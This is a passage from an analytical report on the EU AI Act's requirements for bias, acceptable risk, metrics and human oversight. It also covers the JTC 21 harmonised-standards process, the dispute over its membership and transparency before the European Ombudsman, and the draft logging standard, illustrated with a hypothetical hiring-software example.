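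Human oversight kept almost the same name in the AI Act, but its purpose changed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that data protection law typically connects human oversight with dignity, while the AI Act connects it with reducing risks. They also compare the proposal with a leaked draft dated January 2021, which would have required measures to ensure that overseers could reject a system's output "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The proposal instead stressed the deployer's discretion in organising its own resources. Under the final text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to disregard or reverse an output, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with enough training and authority. A recruiter will therefore be able to overrule ranking software,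 but the Act doesn't guarantee that a manager won't penalise them for doing so.

### What became of fairness

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 10* contains the duty that replaced fairness. Providers must conduct an "examination in view of possible biases" in their training, validation and testing data that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. They must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they have identified. The Commission's proposal required only the examination. Parliament's version of June 2023, which the law firm Baker Botts reproduces in *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, already included the types of harm and the duty to act.

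Legislators strengthened this duty but softened the one on data quality. The proposal required datasets to be "free of errors and complete". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered this unrealistic if read literally, though the preamble already allowed some leeway. The final text requires it "to the best extent possible".

Suppose the hiring company from the earlier sections, whose software shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women, finds few successful women in its training data. It adds more examples, and the rate for women rises to 15%. The company has examined its data and mitigated a bias. Article 10 provides no way to judge whether the remaining gap is too large, because it regulates data and management practices, not shortlisting rates.

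Article 10 also requires providers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to requiring construct validity. If the company trained its software on recruiters' past verdicts, it should have to consider whether those verdicts represent suitability or only the recruiters' preference for certain universities. Again, the Act does not specify what counts as a good answer.

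Checking for bias can also require sensitive data. A company can't compare rejection rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating applicants' ethnicity, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts the use of such information. The 2024 Act therefore allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it when strictly necessary, under certain conditions. The 2026 amendment deleted the paragraph that allowed this, and Article 10 now refers to a new Article 4a. *Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still shows the deleted conditions beside the current text.

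### "Appropriate", "acceptable" and "as far as possible"

Most of these requirements contain a word that somebody has to interpret. Some of these words are about effort. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of biased feedback loops "as far as possible". "Appropriate" is about fit, and Recital 74 ties it to the system's purpose and the state of the art. "Acceptable" is about the remaining risk. A provider may have done everything feasible and still have a system that nobody should use, so evidence of good engineering isn't enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

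Article 9 sets out a procedure for reducing risk to an acceptable level. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and updates its analysis with what it learns after the system goes on sale. It tries to design the risks out, adds controls for those it can't remove, and informs or trains deployers. The remaining risk, both from each hazard and in total, must then be "judged to be acceptable", but the requirement doesn't specify who makes that judgment.

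Article 9 also leaves out risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If twenty employers buy the same software to rank applicants, it may reject the same person twenty times, which is worse than a mistake by one employer. No single product's design causes that problem, so it probably falls outside the provider's duty.

Such open wording is normal in product safety law, where a single EU law on toys covers both trampolines and chemistry sets. Product safety law also relies on manufacturers to check that their own products meet the legal requirements. A 2008 EU decision describes the manufacturer as "best placed to carry out the complete conformity assessment procedure", the formal name for this check, because manufacturers know the design and production process. For medicines, a public authority does the assessment before they go on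 sale.

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart". For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself. Article 9 does not say who judges whether a risk is acceptable, so in these cases the company that wants to sell the software judges first. An authority can disagree later, but it has no numerical threshold for "acceptable" to cite.

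### The metrics the law requires

Article 9 requires providers to test systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting thresholds in advance is a useful safeguard, because a provider of hiring software can't choose a pass mark of 90% after learning that the software scored 91%. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and may well choose one it expects the software to meet.

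To improve measurement, Article 15(2) of the Act requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. The Commission must do this with metrology institutes, which specialise in measurement, and benchmarking authorities. The article sets no deadline and doesn't oblige providers to use the results. The preamble cites EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a precedent. However, an inspector can test a shop's scales with a reference weight, and no equivalent exists for judging whether a job applicant is suitable. Somebody would have to assemble a set of applications and decide which ones deserved an interview. Until harmonised standards are available, providers have to rely on non-binding guidance such as the *Accuracy guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

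The European Commission's *Annex IV* is more concrete. It lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including:

- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", with signed and dated test reports
- the system's accuracy for specific groups, as well as its expected overall accuracy
- what the provider designed the system to optimise, and the trade-offs it made to comply with the law
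- a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for this particular system

Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applications behind the company's 91% came from people under 50, and that the software was right about 94% of them but only 79% of the older applicants. The overall figure is correct (752 + 158 = 910), but it doesn't show that the error rate is more than three times as high for older people. Annex IV requires the company to document both groups' figures and explain why agreement with recruiters is a suitable metric. That explanation is the closest the Act comes to requiring a check that a metric measures the right thing.

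However, Annex IV requires only a description of the metric, not evidence that it predicts anything. A rejected applicant aged 55 has no general right to see the 79% figure. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed of the proposal that providers need to show their technical documentation only to the bodies involved in regulation or conformity assessment.

### Whether acceptable risk amounts to trustworthiness

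Laux and colleagues argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They start from the wording of the 2021 proposal. According to its preamble, conformity assessments were meant to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness of high-risk AI systems", while its rules banned systems with unacceptable risks and allowed high-risk systems whose remaining risks were acceptable. The White Paper had not used acceptability in this way, but the 2019 guidelines had already referred to preventing "unacceptable harm".

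The second premise is that calling a risk "acceptable" is a value judgement, and that the Act leaves this judgement mostly to AI developers. They know the technology, but they also profit from selling it. The people a system makes decisions about had no defined role in the proposal. Laux and colleagues call this paternalistic because experts decide which risks everyone else should bear.

They then cite research on how people come to trust a technology, which finds that trust in institutions and acceptance of risks are strongly correlated. Researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust leads people to accept risks, they must already trust the Act and its authorities before a finding of "acceptable" can reassure them. If acceptance leads to trust, their trust depends on how they see the risks themselves, which may differ greatly from how a developer sees them. A developer's judgement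 does not produce trust by itself in either case.

People may also have good reasons to withhold trust. Groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably doubt credentials that others accept. Attempts to demonstrate trustworthiness can also backfire. When the United Kingdom introduced detailed annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, they seem to have increased mistrust of scientists. Laux and colleagues argue that institutions have to maintain trustworthiness over time through controls, communication and accountability, so a single certification before a system goes on sale cannot establish it.

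Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, where citizens often can't refuse to deal with a system. The findings may apply less well to products that people choose freely, though job applicants also don't choose the software that ranks them.

The argument is right about trust but overstates how simple the Act's test is. Article 9 describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process", and providers must keep monitoring their systems after sale. Acceptable risk alone isn't enough for compliance, because a provider whose system posed very low risks would still break the law if it kept no logs. The claim that the law presents a one-off judgement as trustworthiness better fits the CE mark, a yes-or-no label with which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules.

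In the Act's defence, the law needs a criterion that an authority can apply. The authority has to decide whether the ranking software may stay on the market, and the company needs some idea of that decision before it invests. People's trust in the software varies from group to group, and whether it deserves their trust is too vague a question. An authority can at least examine the parts of risk, such as how often a harm occurs and how serious it is. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a similar, sympathetic reading, in which risk is the basis for proxies of trustworthiness and the CE mark is a rule of thumb that human regulators oversee.

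*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* adds that courts can interpret "acceptable residual risk" through established legal principles, including proportionality and the rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. This would make the criterion easier to apply, but it doesn't settle who should apply it first. Under the AI Act, the provider decides what risk is acceptable and may keep its reasoning in a file. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a public body that also uses the "reasonably practicable" rule, sets and publishes limits, so it can be criticised for them. It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity may normally impose on the public.

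Other law still applies after a finding of acceptable risk. The original Act, as reproduced by ETO, leaves data protection law in force, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that every draft harmonised standard includes a warning that other EU legislation may apply. The 55-year-old applicant can sue an employer for age discrimination even if the provider has judged the risk of it acceptable. This answers much of the complaint about developers' power, at least for applicants who suspect discrimination and can afford to sue, but it does not justify calling the software "trustworthy" in the meantime.

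### Why rights resist certification in advance

Gornet and Maxwell concentrate on fundamental rights. The EU had used harmonised standards and CE marks for safety for decades, but never to attest to compliance with rights. They argue that standards and marks can't do this, because whether someone has violated a right depends on the circumstances, and a court has to decide it.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court accepted the aim of an effective police force but doubted that the rule was necessary, since many police duties need little physical strength and Greece could have tested fitness directly. The size of the gap between men and women did not decide the case, because the court also had to consider the rule's purpose and the alternatives to it. Similarly, hiring software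 that shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women might be legally justified for one job but not for another, and its provider can't know every job for which employers will use it.

Product standards often contain thresholds, such as how long a material must resist fire. Gornet and Maxwell argue that a fairness threshold would amount to an official level of tolerated discrimination, and that companies could stop improving their systems once they were "fair enough". They also discuss face recognition metrics that average error rates across groups. With such a metric, a system with error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 9% for four groups would score the same as one with 3% for each.

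Gornet and Maxwell also expect people to misread the CE mark. Consumers often take it for a guarantee of quality, although the Commission's guide to product rules describes it as an indicator of compliance, not proof. Breast implants and glucose monitors have carried the mark despite serious defects. Job applicants might take the mark on hiring software to mean that the software respects their rights. Gornet and Maxwell would therefore let standards define methods, vocabulary and forms of disclosure, but leave trade-offs and acceptable levels to regulators and judges.

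The contrast with product safety is less sharp than they suggest. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even technical safety standards involve value judgements, such as how much risk to accept when the evidence is uncertain. A threshold can also serve as a warning. US guidelines from 1978 used one this way, for cases where one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the highest group's. The ranking software would fall below that threshold, because 12% is three-fifths of 20%. An investigator would then ask for a justification, since the number alone would not settle the legal question.

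Courts hear only the cases that people bring, and most rejected applicants don't know how a system ranked everyone else. Checks before sale are therefore worth having, even if they can't certify that a system respects rights. Article 27 of the Act adds a check closer to the circumstances of use by requiring some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions, and ordinary private employers are exempt.

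### The early warning and the Commission's defence

Within months of the proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur". They expected companies to find words like "appropriate" too hard to apply directly, and to follow standards because that would be cheaper and safer. Private bodies would write those standards and so decide what the words meant, which involves choices about values in a law about discrimination and other rights. Consumer groups would lack the resources to keep up, and the European Parliament would have no binding veto.

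They also saw a constitutional problem. Since a 1958 ruling, EU law has limited how far the Commission can hand discretionary powers to outside bodies. The limit hardly matters for purely technical aids, but the arrangement might be unlawful if standards determine what the law requires. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the related concern that standards can have "law-like value" without any democratic debate over their adoption. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to give two non-profit organisations access to four harmonised standards because of an overriding public interest. The ruling made standards easier to access but left open whether private committees may decide what the law requires.

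In its defence, the Commission argues that the legislature decides what providers must achieve and standards only describe how, at a lower cost than if each company worked it out alone. Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider would "invent its own proof of adequacy", and assessors could hardly compare one system with another. On the Commission's view, it keeps political responsibility. The Court of Justice took a similar view in 2016, when it found that the Commission has significant control over the standard-setting process. The Act also lets the Commission write its own common specifications if the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns".

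This is a good defence of common methods. If every provider calculated accuracy for older applicants in the same way, authorities and buyers could compare products, and no committee would have to decide how much inaccuracy is tolerable. The defence is weaker for acceptable levels of risk, because the Commission can't substitute its own threshold in a standard and told the Ombudsman it had no plans for common specifications. The committee might not set those levels either. According to VDE, EN 18228, the new standard on risk management, requires criteria for when risks to fundamental rights count as acceptable. If the provider has to supply these criteria, the company selling the software will decide what risk is acceptable, which the legislature left open in Article 9.

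## 2021 to 2026: who writes the standards and what they were asked for

Whether a standard settles what counts as "acceptable" depends on what the Commission asked for and who helped draft it. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and almost two years before it sent them a formal request. In the committee's five working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, but national delegations vote on the drafts. Each delegation must defend the position agreed at home by its standards body's "mirror committee". This description comes from *Bias baked in*, which the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory published in January 2025 after interviewing more than ten people active in European AI standards.

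### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with a version adapted to the final law. It kept the same scope and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and the first standard did not pass its final vote until June 2026.

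The ten subjects are risk management (Article 9 of the Act), the quality and governance of datasets (Article 10), logging (Article 12), information for deployers (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (all Article 15), the provider's quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). Technical documentation, in which a provider has to explain why its metrics suit the system, has no standard of its own. The Commission wants the other standards to cover it, above all the one on quality management. Environmental protection is not a separate subject either, although the Commission names it among the public interests that the standards should protect.

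For most subjects, the Commission requires only that the standards cover every element of the relevant article. It is more specific about accuracy, which it defines as a system's capability "to perform the task for which it has been designed". It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is one of several possible metrics.

The hiring company's 91% is a statistical accuracy because it measures agreement with recruiters, whereas the company designed the software to find suitable candidates. The request therefore separates a property from its metric more clearly than Article 15 does. The standards must also require providers to validate the effectiveness of their metrics. The company could, for instance, compare the software's rankings with how well people later did in their jobs, but it would have that data only for applicants who were hired, not for the good ones its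 software had turned away.

The Commission was less clear about whether the standards should set minimum levels. It tied the accuracy standard to paragraph 3 of Article 15, the duty to declare accuracy, and not to paragraph 1, the duty to reach an appropriate level. But in the next sentence it demanded specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy". A reporting format would satisfy the first instruction, while the second requires somebody to judge what is appropriate. The standards should also supply metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system "where justified". JTC 21 could therefore write the kind of sector thresholds that Bisconti and Galisai call for, or decide that they aren't justified. In the general part of the request, the Commission announced specific requirements of this kind for human oversight, but the section on oversight contains none.

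Under the drafting rules, a clause that only refers readers to another standard does not count as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. The planned trustworthiness framework was to refer readers elsewhere for accuracy and robustness, so by itself it would give the hiring company no presumption of conformity on those two points. Standards must also reflect the "state of the art", by which the Commission means accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A committee can therefore leave out a fairness test that exists only in research papers. This protects companies from unproven methods, but it also means that standards will often lag behind the systems they cover.

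The most unusual demand concerns fundamental rights. The standards must help eliminate or minimise risks to these rights, and to health and safety, that arise from a system's design and development. In a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory on 8 January 2025, the European Commission (2025) conceded that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge". To address this, it required CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection, and to report on how they had made the standards conform with EU law in both areas. The request gives no guidance on how to weigh one right against another, or against cost. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Galvagna (2023) had already warned that standards organisations seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy for such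 decisions. Recruiting experts in fundamental rights does not address the lack of legitimacy.

### Why the international texts did not fit

CEN and CENELEC usually borrow from international standards. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions of ISO texts, and 81% of CENELEC's were adoptions of IEC texts. ISO and IEC already had a joint AI committee, SC 42, which had published standards. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. The Commission allows such borrowing only if the text is compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. In 2023, its Joint Research Centre concluded that the international work was "not fully aligned" with the Act in important respects.

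The main problem was that ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, and the AI Act define "risk" differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which in practice means the objectives of the organisation that applies the standard, and the effect can be positive or negative. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

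Suppose the hiring company learns that its software misjudges 42 of every 200 older applicants, which is the 79% accuracy of the earlier example. The company estimates a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing €200,000, an expected loss of €10,000, while retraining the software would cost €50,000. If risk means the effect on the company's own objectives, as in the ISO/IEC definition, the company should leave the software alone because retraining costs more than the expected loss. Under the Act's definition, it also has to consider how likely applicants are to lose a fair chance at a job and how serious that is for them, though the definition doesn't settle whether it must spend the €50,000. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights", and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until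 it came up in JTC 21.

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, brought the dispute to a head. It requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, so it takes some account of applicants. But it starts from an organisation and its processes, while Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, pointed out that the AI Act is about products.

Article 17 of the Act also requires a management system, but for a different purpose. An ISO/IEC 42001 system helps an organisation pursue its own AI policy, while an Article 17 system has to ensure that the provider complies with the Act. According to the expert active in both committees, large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the European standard. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. The argument delayed the start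 of work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate, but a company has an obvious reason to prefer one worldwide standard, since it then needs only one set of procedures and one audit.

The international texts also contained too few requirements. Many of their clauses use "should" or state principles, and a company gains no presumption of conformity by following a recommendation. The same expert blamed lobbying, saying that "requirements cost industry a lot of money".

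For risk management and trustworthiness, JTC 21 declined to develop standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Members from outside Europe would have had to approve a joint text, and they have no reason to accept definitions from an EU law. ISO's definition of trustworthiness depends on stakeholders' expectations, while the Act sets what a high-risk system must do, whatever its buyers expect. Writing separate standards kept the Act's requirements intact, but it took JTC 21 longer and left international companies with two sets of rules.

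### Counting the experts

The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC and left out ETSI, the third European standards body, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. Critics then asked whether JTC 21 was any different. Since CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom others described as taking part. Including a few from other online sources, such as conference profiles, it found 143 people.

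| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies account for 78 people, or 55%. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership, but saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership. One possible source of bias is that consultants can win clients by advertising their committee work, while civil servants have little to gain from it. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the sample would be missing 57. The share of corporations and consultancies would then be 39% if none of the 57 came from business and 68% if all of them did.

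JTC 21 has since collected its own figures through a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by its task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation leads. The European Commission cited the results when it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority.

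The two counts may disagree less than they seem to. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, people who work directly for corporations make up only 38%. If the questionnaire counted self-employed consultants as independents, the same committee could have a business majority in one count and a non-business majority in the other. How consultants are classified matters because they don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check the categories or the response rate.

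The sample gives less support to the claim that "Big Tech" dominates the committee. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US ones. The US companies' employees and Huawei's four make up about 17 of the 143 people. Corporate Europe Observatory bases the claim of dominance on its interviews, several of them anonymous. One expert described people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, while a small company can usually join only one.

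Membership lists of national mirror committees are better evidence, because they don't depend on LinkedIn and they cover the committees that instruct the voting delegations. Only a few national bodies publish them. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee, and civil society 4%. In the British committee, which still takes part in European standards work despite Brexit, two of 89 members come from civil society. In the Dutch committee, 30 of 52 members come from industry. At least three national delegations regularly had a Microsoft employee as their head. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home, but can argue for it more or less strongly.

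These lists show only who may take part. An officer active in one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the drafts in practice and that at most five write them. Attending every meeting costs money, and the EU pays for some of it. For work on standards of every kind, it gives an average of €1.65 million a year to the small-business body, €1.37 million to the consumer body, €833,000 to the environmental body and €366,000 to the trade unions. The environmental body appears only to monitor the AI work. All four organisations can argue and comment, but they can't vote.

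In its defence, the Commission says that companies have technical knowledge the committee needs and are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

### Consensus and hard choices

The balance of interests matters most when a committee has to choose between values, which JTC 21 seems to do as rarely as possible. Gornet interviewed experts from the committee for the 2025 thesis that also analysed ethics charters, and found that committees avoid hard value choices by keeping their texts general.

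Standards are written by consensus, which favours clauses that let the provider choose the criterion. Suppose a trade unionist, a bank and a software company have to write a rule for hiring software that shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women. They are unlikely to agree on the largest permissible gap, but all three can accept a clause under which the provider "shall define and justify" a fairness criterion. The clause is a proper requirement, and an auditor can check whether the document exists, but it permits a gap of any size. ALTAI asked companies for much the same thing in 2020.

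Gornet therefore sees a risk that the standards will repeat the problem with the ethics charters, whose principles everyone could sign because they left so much undecided. The consequences would be more serious for standards because a cited standard, unlike a charter, carries a presumption of conformity.

People inside the process describe something similar. Hallensleben said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes" for dealing with bias "and then the harm may still be there". These are the views of participants who were willing to talk. Researchers would also need the successive drafts and the minutes to learn how often committees dropped stricter proposals.

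A committee also has reason to avoid such choices. Many of JTC 21's critics, including Gornet and Maxwell, deny that a private body should decide how much discrimination is tolerable, and it is hard to also fault the committee for declining to decide. A fairer criticism is that a general clause can give the impression that the standard settles the question. If JTC 21 leaves the largest permissible gap to others, it could say so in the standard and leave the matter out of the requirements that Annex ZA lists as covered. The Commission's request already requires the annex to state which relevant requirements the standard does not cover.

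### Two rulings on standards as law

The campaign to open up the committee rests on two judgments of the Court of Justice. The first concerned crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which made the floors and ceilings crack. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such rock. On 27 October 2016 the court ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. It also noted that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

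The second is the judgment of 5 March 2024, which gave the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know access to four harmonised standards on toy safety. The court repeated that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In its 2025 request, the Commission acknowledges that people may ask for access to the AI standards on the same basis.

Both judgments concern finished standards. Under the second, a job applicant can read the rule that ranking software must follow, but the court did not decide whether the applicant may also find out who proposed or opposed it.

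### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In its reply of 8 January 2025, the European Commission also wrote of the standards bodies that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". In May, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. On 16 July, still without an answer, the organisation complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. In late August, the Commission replied that it did not hold the documents.

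European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025 with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, and she found the Commission's denial of responsibility difficult to reconcile with the case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

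The Commission answered on 12 February 2026 that the complainant had quoted its denial incompletely. It accepted that it had a duty to monitor in detail and a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. As evidence, it cited its seven observers and a February 2025 review in which about a dozen officials commented on all the drafts. It also told the Ombudsman that CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months, although its 2025 request requires a report every three months.

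The European Commission conceded little on openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment doesn't apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory material would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The rules on expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which in JTC 21 would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its expertise.

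The last argument is convincing but addresses only part of the complaint. The Commission could reject a ban on conflicts of interest and still support publishing the names of the experts' employers, since disclosure excludes nobody. On disclosure, it said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. The argument about legal status is consistent, but it means outsiders gain a right to see the rules only after the committee has made its choices. The public enquiry partly makes up for this, because anyone can comment on a complete draft, though not on the alternatives the experts rejected.

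In an annex to the Commission's answer, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was customary for other standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Their secrecy rules are also somewhat narrower than the complainant had suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. The fuller wording in the Commission's answer applies this ban only when participants use information that isn't in the official minutes and don't have consent. Outsiders can't see the minutes, so this makes little practical difference to them.

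In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. But she noted that the Court of Justice had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting before 16 June about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

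Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The official summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it subjects their standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She also noted its work to increase civil society participation. But she stressed the importance of transparency in procedures that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and made a series of suggestions. In substance, she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures. She announced the outcome on 27 November as a request for the Commission to improve transparency.

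The Ombudsman therefore found that the Commission had acted properly. The campaigners got official support for their main concern but no order to publish anything, because the Ombudsman can't issue binding orders. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, had acquired legal effect six weeks before the decision. By the Commission's own reasoning, the standard's text is now part of EU law, but the record of how the experts agreed on it remains closed. A binding duty of openness would probably need new legislation. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012.

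## 2025 to 2026: what the draft standards ask providers to record and measure

While the Ombudsman was examining how open JTC 21 is, the committee kept rearranging its drafts. The clearest example is the "AI trustworthiness framework", or prEN 18229 ("EN" marks a European standard and "pr" a draft). In November 2024 it was a single working draft. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, it was meant to support five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

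In 2025 JTC 21 divided the draft in two. Part 1 kept logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 took accuracy and robustness, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes with the committee's task group on inclusiveness. In 2026 the committee divided it again, and each subject now has its own part:

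| Part | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Public enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Draft complete; German edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | German project began on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |
| 5 | Robustness | German project began on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

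The enquiry date for Part 1 comes from the Serbian standards body, ISS (2026), and the German dates come from DIN, its German counterpart.

Accuracy and robustness have moved from second place in the series to last. They seemed close to a public enquiry in February 2026, when ETUC (2026) reported that the working group had reviewed the last objections to its accuracy and robustness draft and would soon send the final version to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's portal for quality and standards, listed transparency as Part 2 and left accuracy and robustness out of the series. They reappeared in August as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4, and as DIN's project for Part 5. DIN gives no reason for the move.

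The renumbering left some incorrect references. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but describes it as a standard on transparency. The October 2025 draft on quality management refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy testing, and the May 2026 draft on risk management cites Part 1 by a title it no longer has. These errors are easy to correct, and the committee may already have done so in the published standard on quality management, but they show how hard it is to write several interdependent standards at once while their contents are changing.

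The parts may also be appearing in this order because some are more difficult than others. A committee can agree that a system must keep records without agreeing on how well it must work. Bisconti and Galisai call current methods for evaluating AI immature because small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and systems can often do well on benchmarks through superficial pattern matching. The hiring company can already read a detailed draft on what its software should record, but not one on how accurate it should be.

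### What the logging draft requires

Article 12 of the Act requires every high-risk system to be able to keep logs, which are records the system makes automatically as it runs. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logging draft of May 2026, sets out how providers should build in this capability.

The basic unit is an event, meaning any change in the system's state or circumstances. The draft's examples include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. For the ranking software, events might include an update, a sudden fall in the number of applicants it shortlists, a recruiter overruling it, or a weekly accuracy check that did not run.

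The provider has to work through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the hazardous situations that the system could create, using its risk analysis.
2. It chooses events that would help somebody detect such situations, notice a substantial change to the system, or monitor it after sale.
3. It decides how much traceability the system needs, and answers a set of questions about the hazardous situations. Certain answers bring additional requirements.
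4. It builds the logging, protects the logs and arranges how long to keep them.
5. It describes all this in the technical documentation and the instructions for use, and keeps reassessing which events to log.

The first question in step 3 is whether any possible harm is irreversible. If so, the logs must remain available until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act itself requires providers and deployers to keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

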